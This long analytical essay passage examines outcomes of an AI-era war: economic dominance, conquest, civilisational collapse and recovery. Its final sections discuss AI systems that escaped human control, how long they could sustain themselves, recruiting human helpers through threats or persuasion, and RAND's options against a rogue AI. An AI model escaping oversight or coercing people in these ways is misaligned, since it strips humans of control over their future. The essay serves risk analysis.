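If the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output, and the other countries trade with each other but not with the leader, its share rises to 86 per cent by the time its economy has grown tenfold and theirs two and a half times. By the time the leader's economy has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent. The formula behind these figures eventually gives infinite output, so it can apply only until growth reaches physical limits. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

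The leader must start with more than half of world output, since otherwise the rest could form a larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Copying could prevent one country from outgrowing the rest. American AI would be most valuable when combined with foreign workers and factories, so American companies would compete to sell it to manufacturers in countries such as Germany, whose factories would then build the new robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban profitable sales even to friendly democracies. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that spying would become much harder once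 AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That might protect the AI itself, but customers could still take the robots apart to copy them.

If the leader did get far ahead, it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest could stay dominant even after others had caught up with its technology. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also raises this danger.

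Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, a large omission when rivals are armed. Governments that expected their share of the world economy to fall to 2 per cent would have a strong motive for preventive war. Those with nuclear weapons might keep their independence even with so small an economy, as North Korea has. Such countries could pass all three tests at home and still have almost no say over what happened beyond the Earth.

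### How likely conquest is

Martin's scenario "2084" shows how much a victor might have to achieve by force. In it, unrest paralyses the United States, and Western bans on large training runs let China take the lead in AI. China seizes Taiwan in the early 2030s after a six-month war, then absorbs its neighbours and eventually the world. Many countries surrender without a fight because China's lasers and drone swarms can stop even a very large nuclear missile attack.

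Martin gives this scenario 2 out of 10 for plausibility and 6 for severity, on the same intuitive scales he uses for his war scenarios. The conqueror would have to be confident of winning a nuclear war, or not care how many of its own people died. Martin thinks it would need a military lead of a century or more, and doubts that any country could get so far ahead while technology keeps spreading. He rates this scenario as less severe than his worst war scenario because human life would continue and the regime might not last for ever.

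In another of Martin's scenarios, "Silent Strings", a coalition of radical groups and authoritarian states spreads a totalitarian ideology without conquest, through trade, propaganda and exported surveillance systems. Martin gives the scenario 3 for plausibility because no such coalition exists and nobody has shown that AI can convert whole populations to beliefs against their interests.

Overall, he judges stable totalitarianism to be moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, and war to be high in severity and moderate in plausibility. This ranking is reasonable for the world he assumes, in which AI advances over years and rivals have time to catch up. It is less reliable for an intelligence explosion, after which Forethought expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest. Forethought also thinks that events this century are fairly likely to shape the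 very long-term future, but this includes many outcomes besides tyranny, such as a decent American-led order that lasts indefinitely.

A third scenario, "Freedom in Security", may be the most relevant to the aftermath of a war. In it, democracies that have narrowly escaped AI disasters build a surveillance system against terrorists and rogue machines, and never dismantle it. Survivors of an AI war would have good reasons to accept such a system, and its builders wouldn't need to defeat anyone to establish it.

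### What could still break a victor's rule

The winners may fall out with each other. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who sees this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. A shared ideology could hold the winners together, and a single government could stop parts of its own economy from breaking away. A dictator has no partners to fall out with, but he depends on all his AI systems staying loyal.

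The order might also drift, even with the original AGI there to check it. A constitution has to apply to inventions its writers never imagined, and the stored original predates those inventions too. Enforcers who follow the constitution rigidly may mishandle a new danger, but if they can reinterpret it, small changes could add up over centuries. Forethought expects this problem to fade, because a civilisation will meet fewer surprises once it has made nearly all the discoveries it can. If so, the order would be most fragile in its early years, when its builders understood their technology least.

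The ruler might also change his mind. That is less likely if he never has to defend his views, and Forethought suggests that people may one day be able to make their own beliefs unshakeable.

Permanent world rule looks much less likely than war, because a victor would need both AI that reliably keeps the goals it is given and a way to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. But people living under such rule would have lost most of the means by which others have got rid of tyrants.

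### If nobody wins

A war or race could also end with several AI powers, none able to defeat the others. Past stalemates broke when somebody found a better way to attack, such as using cannon against castle walls. Forethought thinks advanced technology might favour defenders permanently, especially in space, where star systems could be very hard to conquer. Whoever held each system at the start could then keep it indefinitely.

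On Earth, the nuclear stand-off rests on the threat of retaliation, so it stays dangerous however long it has lasted. If the risk of all-out war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it for a thousand years, the risk would have to fall to about one in 10,000 a year.

A lasting stand-off passes the population and industry tests, but whether it passes the control test depends on what happens inside each bloc. The three superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* can't conquer one another, but all are tyrannies, so nearly everybody fails the control test even though no one has won. Forethought notes that a country could use AI to make its own political order permanent without ruling the world, as long as it could keep its share of power. If citizens can still replace their governments, however, a long stand-off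 is expensive and frightening but not an existential catastrophe.

The rivals might do better to agree on a division of power, if they could solve the commitment problem that weakens ordinary treaties. Forethought suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a shared treaty and let each other verify this. Neither could then use these systems to break the treaty, and both would avoid a war. The scheme requires a much better understanding of the inner workings of AI systems than anyone has now, and either side could cheat during the changeover.

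Such a treaty could be very stable but unfair to everyone outside it. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the newly discovered lands beyond Europe between them. France, England and the Netherlands later ignored the agreement because they were strong enough to. Countries left out of an AI-enforced division might never become strong enough. A permanent division of the world between the United States and China would fail the control test for most of the people who live elsewhere, about four-fifths of humanity. It would also fail for later generations in both countries if they could not amend it.

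Forethought says that such treaties need not be permanent. A treaty that expired after fifty years would let people born later decide for themselves, but as the expiry date approached, each side would again have to worry about what the other would do after it ended.

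## Whether survivors could rebuild after a collapse

The war might also end with no victor. Suppose that the AI systems have stopped working or obey people again, but power grids, factories and long-distance trade have failed across most of the world. Recovery would first require enough survivors in groups that can reach one another, and enough food to last until farms are producing again. To rebuild industry, survivors would also need knowledge, tools, energy, metals and political arrangements that let them cooperate.

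### Enough people, within reach of one another

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) studied this first stage in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She judged how likely each of three catastrophes was to cause extinction within about a generation.

| Immediate deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Little | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
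| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the climate and infrastructure are undamaged. In one sentence, the study describes extinction in the third case as "fairly likely", but the rest of the argument makes clear that this is a slip.

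She puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic variety to regrow, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of some inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly. However, those 350 people lived among much larger populations, so their history is weak evidence about whether a group that size could get through a bad harvest alone. Conservation biologists, who also allow for accidents, often give higher numbers. A 2007 review by Lochran Traill and colleagues found a median of about 4,200 across 212 species, though even 4,200 people would be only one in two million of those alive today.

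Survivors would also have to find each other. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have about 1,900 square kilometres, and the nearest other band would be about 40 kilometres away. For groups of 100, the distance would be about 140 kilometres. Oceans and mountains would cut some groups off, but many would gather near rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Rodriguez is more worried that groups might avoid each other for fear of disease. She doubts that thousands of groups would all keep apart for a generation, since larger groups can divide up the work.

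Her most persuasive argument is that many separate groups would all have to die out for humanity to go extinct. If 800 groups each have a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups, it is 45 per cent.

This assumes that the groups' fates are independent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of something that kills every group, such as a much longer winter than expected, the risk of extinction is at least 5 per cent however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges this and points out that the problem would be worse if all the survivors were in one region, such as part of Australia. Her conclusion still seems sound for a war between governments, which would leave very different conditions in different places.

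### Food until farming returns

Rodriguez borrows the term "grace period" from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* for the time when survivors can live on what remains in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Her 2020 study estimates that these supplies would keep billions of people alive for several months to a year. She gave a shorter estimate in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, saying that grain stocks would last a week or two if half the population died. If 99 per cent died, the food could last for years. If 99.99 per cent died, there would be enough of even the scarcest supplies for 50 years, but most would spoil long before then.

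A nuclear war would shorten the grace period by destroying stocks, and smoke could keep the climate cold for up to a decade. For the 90 per cent case, Rodriguez assumes that 55 per cent of supplies are lost and expects the rest to last between one year and ten or more, probably nearer one. Many people who survived the war would therefore starve. She expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions to survive both the war and the famine, and even the lower figure is far above the minimum viable population.

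Fallout would make some farmland dangerous. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 study in which a 10,000-megaton war left lethal fallout on about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. American and Russian arsenals now total closer to 2,500 megatons, which would contaminate about 7.5 per cent if the area shrank in proportion. Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian reactors might also melt down if their backup power failed. These losses would be terrible, but people could still farm elsewhere, especially in the Southern Hemisphere.

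Many survivors would not know how to get food. In the nineteenth century, more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations, because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found nearly all the knowledge that had been missing on several such expeditions, but survivors would still have to apply it successfully before their food ran out. The one to two billion people in subsistence farming households would be much better placed. If a tenth of the survivors among them could keep farming, she thinks, that group would very likely number more than 50 million.

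Farming without modern machinery and fertiliser would also limit how far the population could regrow. Rodriguez's study cites an upper estimate of three billion people, assuming a mostly vegetarian diet and advanced traditional farming methods. In the interview she recalled a figure in the hundreds of millions. Hunting and gathering could support only about 10 million.

### How fast populations have recovered

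If a population grows at a steady rate g, it takes ln(N/N₀) / ln(1 + g) years to get from N₀ people to N. The time to return to 8 billion depends heavily on both the rate and the number of survivors:

| Growth per year | From 10 million | From 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | about 310 years | about 95 years |
| 1% | about 670 years | about 210 years |
| 0.3% | about 2,200 years | about 690 years |

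The top rate is the fastest the world's population has ever grown, reached in the 1960s, when modern medicine was spreading. In the interview Rodriguez also gave a slower estimate for farming societies, of about 240 years to recover from losing 90 per cent of the population. That implies growth of nearly 1 per cent a year, which few farming societies have sustained for centuries. However, survivors would have plenty of empty land and would know about germs. The population of Britain's American colonies doubled roughly every 25 years in the eighteenth century, though partly through immigration.

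The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to recover, according to A Happier World's 2022 video on collapse. This implies average growth of 0.14 to 0.35 per cent a year. Recurring plague slowed the recovery, but in other ways Europeans were better placed to recover than the survivors of a nuclear war would be. Most were already farmers, and the disease left their fields, animals, tools and buildings intact. Technology and the economy continued to develop.

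Cities and countries devastated in the Second World War rebuilt with outside help that might not be available after a global collapse. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima in 1945 and damaged or destroyed nine-tenths of its buildings. Within a few days, a limited train service was running, water pumps were working and a bank had reopened. The population returned to its old level within about a decade. But the rest of Japan could send engineers, food and rails, and the world's largest economy was undamaged. West Germany's industry passed its pre-war output by the early 1950s with the help of American aid and imports.

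A city can take centuries to recover from a collapse. Rome had about a million people at its height and didn't reach that number again until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the fall of the Western Empire. But Rome is a poor measure of how long humanity would take to recover, because people elsewhere went on building states and inventing things.

None of these populations had to regain its old size before industry could advance. Britain had fewer than ten million people when its industrial revolution began, although it also had trade and colonies.

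### Knowledge and tools

Survivors would start with much more than their ancestors had. Rodriguez recalled that the world has about 120,000 libraries. Their books might rot within years or decades in humid places but could last for centuries in dry ones. She expects that dozens or hundreds of useful collections would survive a war and long neglect, mostly far from the targets. People would still need to copy the books before they decayed, so getting printing presses working early would help.

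The most useful knowledge tends to be the most widespread. Far more people understand that germs cause disease than can operate on a brain. Industry would be harder to rebuild, because the knowledge needed to run something like a power grid is split among many workers and manuals. Rodriguez estimates that plenty of chemists with doctorates would survive if 99 per cent of people died, but thinks some critical skills could disappear if 99.99 per cent did.

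Small groups can also lose skills. If only a few young people learn a craft, none may become as good as the best of their teachers, and the skill declines with each generation. Rodriguez gives the example of Tasmanians who lost the ability to make fire, though historians dispute whether this happened. Roman concrete is a clearer case, since people lived among Roman buildings for centuries without making anything as good.

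However, people who want to copy a technology often need only to see a working example. In the nineteenth century Japan sent observers to Europe and brought machines home to take apart, and it industrialised within a few decades. Survivors could also rebuild many tools in stages. For example, a crude kiln can fire heat-resistant bricks, which can then be used to build a kiln hot enough for cast iron.

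Robin Hanson argues in a 2008 chapter on catastrophe and social collapse that losing part of a productive economy can reduce output by far more than that part's share, because people have carefully fitted its skills, machines and organisations to one another. This is a reason to doubt that survivors could rebuild. Chip-making is an extreme example, because a factory may be useless without one chemical from another continent. In an experiment that Rodriguez cites, people ran imaginary power companies serving ten cities. Those who let the cities share spare power were 35 times more likely to have all ten fail together.

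A commenter on her study replied that this would matter little if half of humanity died but nothing else was damaged. Farming makes up only about 5 per cent of the world economy, and much of it produces luxuries, so survivors would have more than enough workers to grow food. They could also concentrate on the best half of the farmland and oil wells. This reply is strong for a pandemic, but Hanson's point is stronger for a war, which would damage machines and transport as well as killing people.

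### Coal, oil and metals

The first industrial societies ran on coal that people could reach with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from losing 99 per cent of its population, but he worries that the lack of such coal would be an obstacle. A Happier World, which summarises his chapter on collapse, warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without easily accessible coal.

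Plenty of surface coal remains for now. Rodriguez mentioned a single mine, in Montana as she remembered it, with more surface coal than people used between 1770 and 1830. Britain mined roughly a billion tonnes in that period, and the world now burns that much in about six weeks. A small industrial society would therefore need very little coal to get started, but continued mining could quickly use up the best deposits.

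The location of coal may matter more than the world total, because survivors in New Zealand who can't cross the Pacific couldn't use a mine in Montana. Australia, which would probably fare better than most countries in a nuclear winter, has large deposits near the surface. A region without coal could use charcoal, as Brazil's iron industry still does, and forests would probably regrow on abandoned farmland. But charcoal takes a lot of wood and labour, so industry based on it would grow more slowly.

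Oil would be harder to extract, because most of what remains needs deep or complicated wells. Survivors could make liquid fuel from coal, but not easily. Old solar panels and wind turbines would provide examples of alternatives, although making new electronics for them might require a larger population than the survivors had. Relying on coal for too long could also cause severe warming.

Metals would be less of a problem, and in some ways easier to obtain than the first time, because cities contain enormous amounts of steel, copper and aluminium that people could melt down without mining and refining ore. A shortage of manufactured fertiliser would be more likely to reduce harvests than to prevent farming. Survivors could get potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones, but modern yields depend on mines and chemical plants.

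Resource depletion seems more likely to delay a first recovery than to stop it. It would become a greater danger if civilisation collapsed several times, since each society would use up some of the easiest coal and phosphate to mine that the last one had left.

### Whether survivors would cooperate

Sociologists who study disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes mostly find that people help each other and that looting is rare. Rodriguez doubts that this would hold in a global collapse, because hurricane survivors expect help to arrive. She predicts violent competition for the remaining food until there is enough for everyone still alive. After that, fighting would be riskier than sharing, and people who farmed together would produce more than people who raided. Some groups would probably keep fighting anyway, but extinction would require nearly all groups to do so.

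People can survive without good government, but industry may need it. Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* gives anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. By that definition, a society could collapse politically while its machines still worked. The machines might then rust because nobody could organise fuel and repairs.

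The Black Death shows how differently survivors' politics can turn out. With fewer workers, labour became more valuable, and serfdom declined in much of western Europe, while landlords in parts of eastern Europe later tied peasants to the land more tightly. Survivors of a modern war would also be short of workers and might revive forced labour. Such a society could regrow and even industrialise, but most of its people would fail the control test.

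Luke Kemp is wary of assuming that the old order was worth restoring. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that inequality makes large states fragile and that many ordinary people were better off after past empires fell. This is a reason not to measure recovery by the size of states and monuments. Kemp doesn't expect people to fare as well after a global collapse today, because most depend on supply chains they could not replace and rulers trying to keep power have nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to doubt that survivors would recover as easily as they did in the past.

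### How long industry might take to return

In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020 and released more than two years later, Rodriguez considered a much worse setback, in which survivors' descendants lose farming and return to hunting and gathering. Farming would probably come back, because people invented it independently in several places after the last ice age. Whether industry would return is harder to predict, because the industrial revolution happened only once and then spread.

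Some economic historians think industrialisation nearly happened earlier, in Song-dynasty China, which had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machinery between 960 and 1127. Others think Britain's industrialisation depended on an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. Nobody can tell from one case whether industrialisation was overdue or lucky.

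Rodriguez's best guess is that farming societies left to themselves would take about 10,000 years to industrialise, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years. She assumes that surviving books, tools and memories would make this 3 to 90 times faster, which gives 100 to 3,700 years. On pessimistic assumptions about how lucky Britain was to industrialise, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

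Rodriguez puts the chance of recovering technological civilisation at 97 to 99.99 per cent. The estimate accounts only for the risk that an asteroid, supervolcano or other natural disaster would kill everyone first, assuming odds of 1 in 870,000 a year. It leaves out the chance that people destroy themselves or never reindustrialise. When she released the draft, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

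*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum et al., 2019) describes several possible paths after a catastrophe, from extinction to a full return of industry. In one, people survive for a very long time but never get beyond farming, which would meet the population test but not the industry test. If that state were permanent, it would still be an existential catastrophe, so a high chance of survival doesn't show that such a catastrophe is unlikely.

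If a collapse left hundreds of millions of people alive, with some working mines and a few regions that still had functioning governments, the survivors would probably rebuild industry, perhaps within a century or two. Recovery is much less certain if only a few hundred thousand scattered people remain. The survivors' skills would then matter a great deal, because their grandchildren might have to rediscover whatever they failed to pass on.

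### The AI contest after rebuilding

A rebuilt world could repeat the contest that destroyed the old one. Its people would know that powerful AI is possible and might have textbooks explaining how it works. A state that ignored the technology would again have to worry that its rivals were developing it.

Chip-making would probably delay this longer than anything else. Wiblin suggested in the interview that survivors could recognise a stored laptop centuries later, but would need a large industrial base to make another. No one has a good estimate of how long that would take. The first time, it took about 75 years to get from the invention of the transistor in 1947 to ChatGPT, and the world already had modern industry at the start. Survivors could skip many dead ends, but might have far fewer people to make the machines, pure chemicals and spare parts. If advanced chips require an economy of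 a billion people, 10 million survivors growing at 1 per cent a year would need about 460 years to reach that size, whereas a billion survivors would only need to rebuild the factories.

The survivors might try to ban AI. Wiblin compared this to the novel *Dune*, set long after humans won a war against thinking machines and outlawed computers. Rodriguez thought such a ban was unlikely to last, because it would need either universal agreement or rulers strong enough to enforce it everywhere. Japan tightly restricted foreign trade and influence for more than two centuries, but gave way after American warships arrived in 1853. A ban on AI alone might do better than one on computers. For a long time only a few factories would be able to make advanced chips, and inspectors could watch them much more easily than today's whole industry. But the first state to rebuild those factories would have the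 most to gain by refusing inspection.

Haydn Belfield, whose chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* covers collapse and recovery, thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though possible. In a comment on A Happier World's post, he wrote that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. Survivors might have learned to fear arms races, but they might also have learned that a group needs to be better armed than others to secure food.

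A simple calculation supports Belfield's emphasis. Suppose that whenever civilisation reaches the AI contest, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting through safely, a 20 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance of collapse, and that it rebuilds after 90 per cent of collapses. The chance P of eventually getting through is then

P = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 × P, which gives P ≈ 0.68.

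Just after a collapse, before rebuilding, the chance of eventually getting through a contest safely is 0.9 × 0.68, or about 62 per cent. If worse institutions cut the chance of getting through each later contest safely to 30 per cent, and the chance of collapse stays the same, the overall chance falls to 37 per cent. If better institutions raise the chance for each contest to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a high chance of rebuilding would not be enough. Even if survivors always rebuilt industry, those with worse institutions would have only a 43 per cent chance.

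## Whether people could regain control from AI systems that outlast the war

After a nuclear war, the worst physical dangers ease as soot washes out of the air, fallout decays and harvests recover. AI systems that escaped human control during the war could stay dangerous for much longer, because they might repair themselves, adapt to attempts to stop them, and seize or destroy rebuilt power stations. They could prevent survivors from restoring industry even if the survivors had enough food, coal and engineers.

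Whether people could regain control depends mainly on how long the AI could run without human labour. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a strict test of AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. An AI population passes if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. With today's kind of hardware, it would need robots to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings. An AI that failed this test because it couldn't make new chips could still stop people from rebuilding for a generation if it kept its old ones running for thirty years.

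### What today's AI systems need from people

| Need | What people do now | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Supply fuel, run power stations, balance the grid | Most grids would probably fail within hours or days; some dams might run for weeks or months, and solar panels for years |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and water supplies | Chips would overheat and shut down within minutes of a failure |
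| Repairs | Replace broken parts | Faults would build up over weeks and months |
| Networks | Mend cables, replace equipment | Sites would gradually lose contact with each other |
| New chips | Run a supply chain that spans the world | Existing chips would wear out after about five to seven years |

The chip lifetime comes from AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. The other times are rough estimates, since nobody has ever left a modern grid to run unattended. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days.

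Data centres' power demand also swings sharply enough to damage their own equipment. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that a gigawatt data centre uses as much power as a city the size of Boston, and that half of this demand can appear or disappear every few seconds. Some companies now want to generate their own electricity. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports plans to do so at 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, using gas turbines, generators and fuel cells. Such a site would not lose power as soon as the grid failed, but somebody would still have to maintain the turbines and keep the gas flowing.

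In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how much human labour AI systems will need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. Lee points out that these people can't all live in one place. If a part needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

The AI would lose its chips gradually. If they failed at random after six years on average, about 19 per cent would still work after ten years and 0.7 per cent after thirty. An AI that started with a million chips would then have fewer than 7,000, which could still run many copies of a model. It could make its chips last longer by keeping most switched off as spares. With a few solar panels and some capable robots to scavenge parts, a small system might run for years without a power grid or a chip plant. Survivors could not be sure that the AI was gone even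 if they saw the big data centres shut down.

### How soon machines could do this work

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of existing within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never exist.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Factories already produce humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, in which case better AI would quickly make the existing robots more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have a delicate sense of touch and heal when cut, while a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow would not be very useful. Lee once visited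 a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

Lee also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. This would make good business sense in peacetime, but it would leave the AI dependent on people. A factory that needs only one worker for every hundred it used to employ would still stop if that worker stayed at home.

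Chip-making is harder still, because engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because it is profitable, and that smarter systems could work out the rest by trial and error. After a war, however, trial and error would use up materials that nobody was replacing. Cotra also thinks superintelligent systems might skip robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves.

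IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where robots have built other robots around the clock since 2001. The factory still needs electricity and materials from elsewhere, so this is only one step of a long process.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if machines took over the whole process. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output about tenfold. Fully automated factories would come next, and then machines that build things on a very small scale. They estimate that factories able to copy themselves could double the world's stock of robots in about a year, compared with six years for the last doubling. Later doublings might take only weeks or days. They cite fruit flies, whose numbers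 can double in days, as evidence that fairly complicated things can reproduce that fast.

Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million requires about ten doublings, which would take sixty years at the present rate or ten years at one doubling a year. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings. If it started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the same increase would take a little over five years.

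Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and admit that it depends on many assumptions. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who say that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that shortages of raw materials would stop the growth, because past economies have found substitutes. But those economies had trading partners and skilled workers, and an AI in a ruined world might have neither.

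Lee's doubts about repairs and the last 1 per cent of each job seem well founded for the next several years. AI systems that survived a great war starting in 2026 would almost certainly depend on people, but this is much less safe to assume for a war in the 2040s. Military rivalry could hasten the end of that dependence, because a country whose factories need no workers can keep fighting after its workers have fled or died. The first country to build such factories need not have the best AI. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance.

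### If the AI still needs people

An AI that depends on human labour would decline along with the economy that supports it. AI Impacts concludes that such a system would probably doom itself by killing everyone. To avoid this, it would first have to practise making chips and running a power grid, and people are more likely to notice a practice chip plant than a lie about the AI's goals. One reader objected that the post overlooks obvious ways around these problems because it was written without a serious attempt to solve them from the AI's side. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the AI would be helpless, but a weaker one of the narrower claim that an AI with long-term goals would be taking a huge gamble by killing everyone.

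Survivors could therefore refuse to repair the AI's equipment, cut off its power, or wait. They would have to act together, which may be the hardest part. Hungry people might well work for an AI that offered food, medicine or protection from the next town. Cotra thinks AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work. She worries especially about the stage when an AI needs only a few hundred or a few thousand helpers, because it could recruit that many through threats or persuasion. An AI that needs tens of millions has to keep a whole society working, and a strike by a small part of that society might stop the machines.

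Switching the AI off could also hurt the people who did it. If the same systems ran the water supply or distributed the remaining food, survivors would need another way to do these jobs before shutting them down.

### If the AI can maintain itself

Waiting would reduce people's chances of regaining control from an AI that can expand without human help. If its factories doubled in size every year, they would be about a thousand times larger after a decade. A human population growing at 1 per cent a year, which is fast for a farming society, would grow by about 10 per cent in that time. Even if the factories doubled only every six years, they would grow about a thousandfold in sixty years, while the population would grow by about 80 per cent.

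People would have their best chance of regaining control at the beginning, when they would also be hungriest and least organised. After that, they could do little but hope that something went wrong for the AI. Cotra lists problems it would face, such as heat and pollution from its own industry, shortages of raw materials, and solar storms that damage electrical equipment. An AI that failed to prepare for one of these might break down without any human resistance, though survivors could not count on it.

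Such an AI would not necessarily kill the survivors. It might leave farmers in a region it had no use for alone for generations while they grew in number, which would meet the population test. But they could rebuild industry only as far as the AI allowed, and they would have no control over its decisions.

Many systems would fall between these two cases. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining people are. An AI might also be intelligent enough to maintain itself but have too few robots to do it. Survivors might have years to act or only months, and would find it hard to tell which.

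### Whether war damage would help

A war could destroy the data centres, power stations and chip plants that an AI needs. The power supply might be its weakest point. A new data centre can be running within a year, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, but the energy infrastructure for it can take a decade to build. An AI that could sustain itself in a working economy might not be able to do so after a war had wrecked that economy.

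Destroying every copy of the AI would be much harder. Suppose that a war has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each site that holds a copy, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys them all is about 60 per cent with 10 sites and 0.6 per cent with 100. A supply chain is easier to break because it needs every supplier. If chip-making depends on 20 separate suppliers and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that they all survive is only 12 per cent. War is therefore more likely to cut an AI off from replacement parts than to destroy every copy of it. This helps people if the AI needs those parts soon, but very little if it has large stocks or can make its own.

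Military AI systems are the most likely to be already protected against attempts to regain control. Armies scatter their equipment, protect it against attack, store spare parts and give it separate power supplies so that it keeps working if an enemy cuts it off. The same precautions would protect an AI system from the army that used to control it, and the system may also have weapons.

The war would weaken people as well. Famine and disease don't affect machines, although smoke that blocks sunlight would reduce the output of solar panels. An engineered disease might be the worst case, since it could kill the engineers without damaging any data centres. The AI would soon fail too if it still depended on those engineers, but otherwise it would keep its industry and no longer have opponents.

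Overall, war damage probably helps survivors against today's kind of AI and hurts them against a self-sufficient one. It isn't a sensible way to regain control in either case, because people depend on the same power stations and factories and, unlike AI systems, can't mostly be put into storage until these are repaired.

### What governments could try

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures. He assumed a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened a catastrophe. He looked for measures the United States could take quickly and on its own, with effects worldwide.

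| Measure | Cost to people | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which would damage electronics on the ground | Widespread loss of power, communications and computing, and possibly nuclear retaliation | Buildings and modern designs protect much equipment, and nobody can predict how much damage the explosions would do |
| A shutdown of the global internet | Loss of essential services, and of the network people would use to organise a response | The AI might find other routes, and a shutdown would contain it rather than remove it |
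| Specialised AI that takes over the rogue system's computing resources or deletes it | Less destruction, but the new AI could do unintended harm or escape control as well | The tools are speculative, and restrictions that keep them obedient might make them too weak |

Vermeer judged none of the three reliable, though he thought the specialised AI more likely to work than the other two. The explosions in space could leave people worse off, because an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover while people had lost the equipment they needed to fight it. He concluded that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis, and that planning with other countries beforehand could give them better options if one came.

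He assumes a very hard case, in which the AI can survive without human maintainers. He also left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be a critical part of any response. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply to a damaged system that runs on a few known sites. After a war, shutting down what remained of the internet would also harm people less, because they would already have lost most of what it provided. But there might be no government left to do it.

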